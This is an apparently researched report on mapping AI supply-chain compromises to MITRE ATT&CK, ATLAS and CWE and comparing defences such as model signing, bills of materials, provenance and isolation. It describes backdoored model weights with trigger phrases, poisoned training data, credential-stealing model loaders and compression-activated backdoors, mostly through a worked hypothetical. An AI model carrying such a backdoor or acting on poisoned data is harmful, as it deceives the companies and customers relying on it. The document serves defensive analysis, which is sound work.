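ATLAS is still needed after release 20 of ATT&CK. MITRE's summary of the release mentions new "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" for company networks but doesn't connect them with supply chains. It also describes a new campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure, which differs from attacking an AI system through its suppliers. For T1195, the clearest AI-related change is still the addition of agent instruction files to T1195.001.

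### Four published approaches

Security companies and government agencies have published their own mappings, which agree about packages but not about models.

Bosch AIShield's *AI/ML Supply Chain Risk Mapping*, part of the documentation for a commercial product that scans AI files, assigns labels mainly by file type. It puts Python files, notebooks and lists of required packages under T1195.001 and AML.T0010.001. It puts model files under T1195.002 and AML.T0010.003, and also gives corrupted datasets as an example of T1195.002.

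This method is quick and consistent, but it gives the same ATT&CK label to very different attacks. It assigns T1195.002 to a pickle that runs code when loaded, an ONNX model with a backdoor in its architecture, and a path-traversal error in a safetensors model split across several files. The choice of T1195.002 also conflicts with a remark elsewhere in the document that the dependencies of machine-learning systems "often include pre trained models". If a model is a dependency, T1195.001 is the better label.

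ThreatRoundup classified individual incidents instead. Its T1195.001 label for the ARTEX models conflicts with Bosch AIShield's method, which would place them under T1195.002.

Verma and Patel use ATLAS to classify model backdoors, drawing on demonstrations and a review of how attackers can reach models. They sort backdoor behaviour into tactics such as poisoning, evasion and changes to model files. Using ATLAS avoids the question of whether weights are software, but it may be less convenient for a security team that records its other incidents in ATT&CK.

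Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2025), uses a third catalogue in its guidance on AI supply chains. Where possible, it maps risks to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the American standards institute. The guidance focuses on what is unique to AI and refers readers to ASD's general supply-chain advice for the rest.

| Case | Bosch AIShield | ThreatRoundup | Label by what the victim received |
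|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious Python package | T1195.001 | Not covered | T1195.001 |
| A downloaded model whose loading code steals credentials | T1195.002 | T1195.001 | T1195.001 |
| A downloaded GGUF model with a malicious template | T1195.002 | No T1195 label | T1195.001 |
| Poisoned data that only changes a model's answers | T1195.002 | Not covered | T1195, parent only |

The "Not covered" cells refer only to ThreatRoundup's two reports on malicious models.

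Bosch AIShield doesn't describe any test of its mapping. One way to test a mapping would be to have two analysts label the same incidents without consulting each other, then measure how often they agree. Because some agreement would occur by chance, researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the analysts choose between T1195.001 and T1195.002 for 50 malicious models and agree on 35, or 70 per cent. If each uses both labels equally often, they would agree on about 50 per cent by chance, so κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Even a κ of 1, which means perfect agreement, would show only that people can apply the mapping consistently. Two analysts who sorted by file extension would agree almost every time, even if file extension were a poor basis for the choice.

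### A procedure for mapping an incident

The disagreements over models come largely from labelling a type of file instead of a particular event. The following procedure starts with the event.

1. Choose one victim. Write down what the victim received and who supplied it.
2. Identify what the attacker altered, and when. If the victim already held it, T1195 doesn't apply.
3. Decide whether the altered item gave the attacker a foothold. If it did, use T1195.001 for a component or development tool and T1195.002 for a finished application. If it didn't, use the parent entry T1195 with a note saying so.
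4. Add the ATLAS sub-technique for the component or delivery channel.
5. For CWE, name the product that had a flaw and the condition that allowed the attack to succeed.
6. Choose the most specific entry that describes this condition, and check on its page that MITRE allows mapping to it.
7. If no entry fits, record that. Note the versions of ATT&CK, ATLAS and CWE.

Mistakes are likely in step 5. Alec Summers, who leads MITRE's CVE and CWE projects, says in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that people sometimes choose an entry for a vulnerability's outcome instead of its cause. "An attacker stole credentials" describes an outcome, whereas "the application runs code from any model repository a user names" describes a condition that the developers could have changed beforehand.

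An analyst can record CWE-506 for a malicious package or loader and still look for a flaw in the software that accepted it.

Summers also says that mappings tend to be more precise when they come from organizations that assign CVE identifiers to their own products, because these organizations know how the products work. Automated tools can speed up mapping, but they may repeat errors if they were trained on poor examples. This is a particular risk for model files, where a tool trained on existing CVE records might copy doubtful labels, such as CWE-76 for the llama-cpp-python template flaw.

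For step 6, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* advises analysts to consider whether a weakness is unique to AI or a general one that also appears in AI software. If it is unique, a high-level class or pillar may still apply, so analysts can use a broad entry such as CWE-1357 when nothing narrower fits.

### One repository with three attacks

Suppose an attacker publishes a model repository called support-helper, and the chatbot company downloads it. The repository contains a Python loader, weights and 2,000 sample customer conversations.

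The company's import tool turns on trust_remote_code for every model, so the loader runs and steals cloud credentials from a developer's machine. The weights have a backdoor that makes the chatbot approve any refund request containing a certain phrase, and the chatbot application pays the refund without checking the order. The company also mixes the sample conversations with its own reviewed examples to train a second model to sort complaints. The sample conversations are poisoned, so it learns to file complaints about one supplier as praise.

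| Component | ATT&CK | ATLAS | Weakness in the company's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | T1195.001 | AML.T0010.001 | CWE-829 in the import tool |
| Weights | T1195, with a note that the attacker gained no foothold | AML.T0010.003 | CWE-1426 in the chatbot application |
| Sample conversations | T1195, with the same note | AML.T0010.002 | CWE-349 in the training pipeline |

The loader has the clearest classification because stolen cloud credentials can give an attacker access to the company's systems. AML.T0010.001 describes a program better than AML.T0010.003 does, though an analyst could argue for the latter because the loader arrived as part of a model. The loader also has the label CWE-506.

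For the weights, CWE-1426 describes the missing check on refunds. If the company had ignored a warning about the publisher, CWE-1357 would apply too.

CWE-349 fits the dataset only because the company mixed it with reviewed examples. If the company had trained the second model on the sample conversations alone, none of the entries considered here would fit well, because the data came unaltered from its publisher. For the same reason, checking the publisher's hashes would not have helped with any of the three components.

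The labels change if the company sells a desktop program that includes support-helper. If the customer's copy runs the loader, the customer has received a malicious application, which is T1195.002. If the company removes the loader but keeps the backdoored weights, the customer receives an altered product that gives the attacker no foothold, and only the parent entry, T1195, applies.

Some incident databases may accept only one ATT&CK label. T1195.001 would then be the best choice for the chatbot company, because the loader gave the attacker access. The record should still list the other two components, because someone who read only "T1195.001" might delete the loader and replace the stolen credentials but leave the backdoored chatbot and the biased complaint sorter running.

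### Should MITRE extend T1195 or keep these attacks in ATLAS?

In the support-helper example, the company downloaded one repository from one attacker, yet an analyst needs two catalogues to describe what happened. This is the main drawback of the present division. Extending T1195 to weights and data would let a security team keep the whole incident in ATT&CK, where it probably records other intrusions. MITRE has already extended T1195.001 beyond conventional code by adding SKILL.md files.

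ATLAS also has fewer cases. When Trend Micro announced its registry study, it said that MITRE had accepted only 31 ATLAS case studies since 2020. ATT&CK release 20 covers 182 groups and 61 campaigns, though these figures count different things and allow only a rough comparison. MITRE is adding material on AI threats, however. Cunningham (2026), who manages research at its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, says that more threat content and faster incident reporting will help defenders prepare for attacks on AI.

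The argument against a full extension is that many of these attacks, like the one on the complaint sorter, give the attacker no foothold. ATT&CK also mainly documents behaviour seen in real attacks, and no attack using backdoored weights has yet been confirmed. ATLAS marks AML.T0010 as "realized", but that technique also covers malicious software, so the label may not refer to backdoored weights.

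ATLAS has a practical advantage for weights too. To choose between T1195 and its sub-techniques, an analyst must know whether the tampered model's backdoor gave the attacker a foothold. If the backdoor's trigger is still unknown, finding this out could take a long time or be impossible. AML.T0010.003 depends only on which component the attacker compromised, so the analyst can record it immediately.

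A limited extension of T1195 would solve most of the problem. MITRE could name model repositories in T1195.001 and state that the entry covers their loaders, pickle files and chat templates. Attackers have already used all of these, and the files resemble the packages and instruction files it already covers. Weights and datasets that only change a model's answers could stay in ATLAS, with a cross-reference from T1195.

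A new T1195 sub-technique for AI models would be easier to find, but it would separate a malicious Python loader in a model repository from the same program in a PyPI package. The case for adding it would be much stronger if an attacker used backdoored weights to break into a company's network, because that attack would meet ATT&CK's standard of evidence and fit the Initial Access tactic.

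## Which defences work against which kind of compromise?

If the chatbot company had run support-helper's loader without access to cloud credentials, the attacker could not have stolen them, but the chatbot would still have paid false refunds. Defences differ in what they check about a component.

| Question | Defences |
|---|---|
| Is this the file I chose before? | Version pinning, recorded hashes |
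| Who made it? | Signatures, trusted publishing |
| What is in it? | Bills of materials |
| How was it built? | Build provenance, independent rebuilding |
| What can it do if it is malicious? | Isolation, least privilege, restricted network access |

Model-file scanners, backdoor detectors and data filters try to judge whether the component itself is harmful, and all of them miss some attacks.

### Pinning and its conflict with updating

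MITRE recommends pinning a GitHub Action to a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of its code, rather than to a tag, which the owner can move. Projects that had done this before March 2026 would not have received the attackers' code through the altered trivy-action tags. To avoid the compromise, LiteLLM would also have had to pin the Trivy scanner itself.

Developers can also pin models and datasets, by requesting a specific revision of a model repository or recording a hash of each image in a dataset. As with packages, pinning does not protect them if the pinned version is already malicious.

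A pinned component gets no security fixes until someone changes the pin. MITRE's mitigations for T1195 include both locking versions and checking for outdated or vulnerable dependencies, so a team has to decide how quickly to accept new releases. Waiting a day would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, because the malicious versions stayed on PyPI for less than three hours each time. A one-day wait would not have helped with the Paperclip skills, which remained malicious for about three weeks before Vercel and GitHub removed them.

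### How a model is signed and verified

In April 2025, Google announced the first stable version of a library for signing models, developed with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) (Google, 2025). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the accompanying standard that June. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and IBM, recommends the OMS format. The procedure below follows the coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), with details of the Sigstore signing system from *Sentry* (2025).

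1. The producer's software computes a hash of every file in the model repository. It can split very large files into portions and hash each one.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The producer supplies a signing key. With Sigstore, the producer logs in to an existing online account and receives a certificate that links this identity to a short-lived key.
4. The software signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the method works with any model format. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log.
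5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the identity the user expects.
6. It computes the hashes again from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. If any file differs, the check fails.

Verifying a model's signature depends on the user knowing who should have signed it. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes both the expected signer's identity and the login service that confirms it. Without an expected identity to check against, a lookalike model would pass, because its publisher can sign it with their own account.

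### What a valid signature does not show

The Coalition for Secure AI treats a signature as proof that an identified party made a claim. The claim may be about the files' integrity, how the model was made, or a property such as a benchmark score. A valid signature doesn't make the claim true, so a supplier can sign a model that it has backdoored. The Coalition says users can stop trusting a supplier who makes a false claim, but they must first discover that it was false.

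A signature also covers only the files in the manifest. Arif and colleagues note that publishers commonly sign weights or packages but leave out templates and settings, where their tampered wrappers hid the attack. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would have stopped that attack but not the Mir2k models, because the attacker owned the account and could have signed the new templates too.

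Trusted Publishing applies a similar identity check when someone uploads a package. A project registers its build workflow with PyPI, which gives that workflow a short-lived credential. The check offers no protection if an attacker controls the workflow, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

### Who signs models, and who checks?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and says it is the first major model hub to offer this. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle as a hub with integrated signing, but describes only an experiment and a prototype there. In its description of its signing project, OpenSSF says that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training.

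An earlier study by Jiang and colleagues, cited by Cesarano and Monperrus in April 2026, found that provenance information on Hugging Face was often incomplete and rarely signed. No one appears to have published a count of signed models on any large public hub.

Signing protects against a malicious hub altering a model only if users verify what they download, although the Coalition for Secure AI says that signing means this risk is "completely eliminated". Some users who could check signatures may not. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing signature checks when servers download models "remains manual". An add-on for Kubernetes can check models automatically before a program starts, but only for programs that an administrator has labelled for it.

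Processing time is another obstacle. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models exceed a terabyte and that anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a model has to hash and sign it again. It argues that CPUs are too slow to do this at every stage and proposes hashing models on the accelerators that run them.

### Bills of materials

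A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in a product and their versions. It helps a company find affected products faster after a compromise, but it doesn't block the malicious package. A company with complete SBOMs could have looked up which of its products contained LiteLLM 1.82.7, including those that included it only as a dependency of another package.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds information about models and data, such as the base model, training data sources and known limitations. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, describe the AIBOM as still "in its infancy" for recording security information. As with signatures, no count of AIBOMs on a major hub appears to be available.

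In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, which pairs five billion images with captions, included over 1,000 items of child sexual abuse material. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but according to Cesarano and Monperrus, no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it. A separate AIBOM for each model would help identify these models only if publishers filled it in honestly and others could search all the records together.

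### Build provenance

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for build provenance with increasing levels of assurance. It centres on a record, usually signed by the build service, of the source and process that produced a file. A related system, in-toto, records each step of a pipeline.

In October 2026, a provenance record might have exposed the malicious LiteLLM release by naming the lookalike repository as its source. This would have worked only if someone had compared that source with the expected one and the attacker had been unable to falsify the record. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto move trust from the file to whoever vouches for it. An attacker who controls a legitimate training cluster can therefore produce a backdoored model with valid provenance.

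Outsiders can sometimes check ordinary software without relying on that record, by rebuilding the program and comparing the result. More than 96 per cent of packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, passed this test in Debian's continuous rebuilds. Training is too variable for this, so Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that outsiders repeat the predictable steps, such as data preparation and compression, and rely on provenance only for the training itself.

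#### Rebuilding compressed models

Even compression is currently hard to check. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that producers usually sign the original weights, while many people run a GGUF copy that someone else compressed. The person who made the copy can sign it too, but that signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. For 148 of them, the original weights and any data used to guide compression appeared to be available. This is an upper estimate because, for some fine-tuned models, it counts the parent's weights instead. Nineteen model cards listed the compression software's release, but no repository recorded the full build environment, so none met the researchers' standard for an exact rebuild.

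Most of the files could be reproduced once the missing details were known. In a trial of eight compressed files, two for each of four models, the model cards gave enough information to reproduce only one exactly. When the researchers supplied two details the cards left out, the format used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, they could reproduce seven on x86 processors and five on ARM. Publishers could make copies easier to verify by fixing the rounding setting, which had almost no effect on quality in the one model tested.

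An exact match matters because small differences can hide tampering. When Liu and Tsai allowed for ordinary variation between computers, an attacker could change up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights by one step each without detection. A targeted change to another part of the model evaded their statistical test.

Rebuilding also can't detect a problem in the original weights. If an attacker designed them to become harmful when compressed, as in *Mind the Gap*, a verifier would get the same harmful file and a matching hash.

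### Isolation and least privilege

Isolation limits the damage if earlier checks have failed. If LiteLLM had kept its publishing credentials out of the environment where it scanned its code, the malicious Trivy release could still have run there in March, but those credentials would not have been there to steal.

Restricting network access can stop malware from sending out what it has found, but only if the restriction covers the channel the malware uses. The torchtriton package used DNS queries, which a company might allow even while blocking ordinary web traffic. The models built by the ARTEX agent sent stolen data to Hugging Face, a site that an AI developer would probably have approved. A rule that allows downloads from Hugging Face but blocks uploads would be safer than one that allows all traffic to the site.

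Isolation doesn't stop a backdoored classifier from approving a fraudulent loan, because the approval is a normal output. A company can still limit the damage by checking what the application does with that output. In the support-helper example, comparing each refund with the original order would have blocked false refunds even if no one had found the trigger. Many open-ended answers, such as medical explanations, have no comparable check.

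### ATT&CK's mitigations and detections

MITRE lists six mitigations for the parent technique T1195. Five are choosing dependencies carefully and locking their versions, installing from an internal repository of approved packages, updating software, scanning for vulnerabilities, and limiting programs' permissions. The sixth, verifying the operating system as a computer starts, has little to do with packages, models or data.

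MITRE wrote these mitigations for software, but some also suit models and data. For example, a company can keep an internal collection of approved models and datasets. Code review, however, doesn't work on model weights. MITRE doesn't list the mitigation on permissions under T1195.001, even though the revised description there includes a warning that skills run with the agent's permissions.

MITRE's detection strategies describe sequences of events for defenders to look for on Windows, Linux and macOS. DET0537, for the parent technique, has three stages:

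1. New or updated software arrives from an unusual source, or its signature or hash does not match.
2. The installer writes programs to unexpected places or replaces existing ones.
3. When the software first runs, it loads suspicious components or starts unexpected processes, possibly followed by connections to new destinations.

DET0009, the detection strategy for T1195.001, starts with a package manager, compiler or development environment. It looks for newly written files that run scripts or open a command line, followed by connections to unfamiliar or unapproved servers.

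DET0537's first stage would have partly missed the March attack on LiteLLM, because users got the package from PyPI with a matching hash. The attack's extra Python processes and connections to an unfamiliar domain were easier to spot. A malicious pickle can leave similar traces if it starts another program, though neither detection strategy mentions model files.

The same signs are more ambiguous with skills, because a coding agent routinely opens a command line and downloads files. A defender therefore needs to know which actions the user's task required. A model that only gives wrong answers leaves none of these signs, whether the cause is backdoored weights or poisoned data. If a backdoor makes an agent download a Trojan, the detections could catch the download, but only after the trigger has appeared.

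### What governments and industry ask for

The guidance on AI supply chains from ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) both give separate advice for each part of the supply chain. The Coalition published its paper in June 2025. The Centre published its guidance on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined in releasing the Centre's guidance.

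| Part | ASD and its partners | Coalition for Secure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Quarantine and test outside data; use reputable sources; check hashes and signatures; clean the data | Record sources, versions and every change; restrict and log access to storage; record how much training draws on each source |
| Models | Use formats that cannot run code; prefer models with AIBOMs; test regularly; keep a registry of approved versions | Sign weights and intermediate versions; refuse models without provenance; keep tamper-proof records of evaluations |
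| Software | Verify and scan it; keep an SBOM; limit its permissions | Pin dependencies with hashes; keep SBOMs and SLSA records; replace unsafe formats such as pickle |

The Coalition advises recording how much training draws on each source, which would help detect an attack that document hashes would miss. A developer might take 80 per cent of the training text from highly trusted sources and 5 per cent from forums. An insider could raise the forums' share, giving poisoned posts more influence without changing any of them. A secure record of the proportions would reveal the change, but not which posts were poisoned.

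The Australian guidance says that hashes and signatures cannot reveal changes made before a publisher released the data. It also suggests training several models on different datasets or subsets and comparing their results. This could expose poisoning that affects only one model, but the results may not differ until an input contains the trigger. To catch this, a company would need to keep running the models side by side, which the guidance warns may be too costly for lower-risk uses.

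Some of the advice is less practical for AI than for ordinary software. The Australian guidance recommends reproducible builds for models. Users follow the publisher's instructions and compare the result with a checksum, but reproducible builds don't work for training. The guidance also recommends performance tests to find poisoned models, though these would usually miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

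The Coalition recommends that two people review changes to the code that defines a model. This makes an attack by one insider harder, but it fails if an attacker controls both people's accounts, as happened with the release approval in the second LiteLLM attack.

### What developers report

Nguyen and colleagues collected more than 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects, starting with models listed in January 2025, to learn which problems developers meet in practice. Only about 1 per cent of the posts contained explicit security terms, so the researchers trained a small language model to recognize other security discussions, which brought the total to 312,868. Only 320 of these mentioned a CVE identifier, which means the public record of vulnerabilities covers little of what developers discuss.

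The researchers then read and classified a random sample of 753 posts, 368 from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub, after removing false matches. They identified 32 types of problem and 24 types of solution. Since one post could mention several problems or solutions, the totals in this table exceed the number of posts.

| Subject | Mentions of problems | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
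| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Software problems had about 39 mentions of solutions per 100 problems, compared with 20 for models and 8 for data. These figures only roughly measure what developers can fix, because a software change sometimes solves a model problem. Still, the solutions for models were mostly better prompts and filters for unsafe output, which leave the weights unchanged. The six solutions for data concerned keeping information confidential and would not prevent poisoning.

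The study also defines security broadly, so its table is not a count of attacks. The largest group of problems was incompatible software, which can make a program crash, and the model problems include endless repetition. The table still supports the view that developers have more established remedies for software than for models and data. Even for software, developers discussed sandboxing but seldom adopted it because of its complexity.

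### Comparing the defences

In the table below, "stops" means the defence prevents the attack when a team applies it correctly. "Limits" means it prevents some cases, reduces the harm or speeds up the response. The last two columns assume that the model or data was compromised when its supplier published it.

| Defence | Approved file changes later | Malicious new release of a genuine product | Lookalike download | Compromised model makes an agent run malware | Compromised model or data only changes answers |
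|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning with recorded hashes | Stops | Limits | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |
| Checking the signature and signer | Limits | Limits | Limits | Does not address | Does not address |
| Trusted Publishing | Does not address | Limits | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address |
| Bills of materials and build provenance | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
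| Isolation, least privilege and network restrictions | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Does not address |
| DET0537 and DET0009 | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Does not address |
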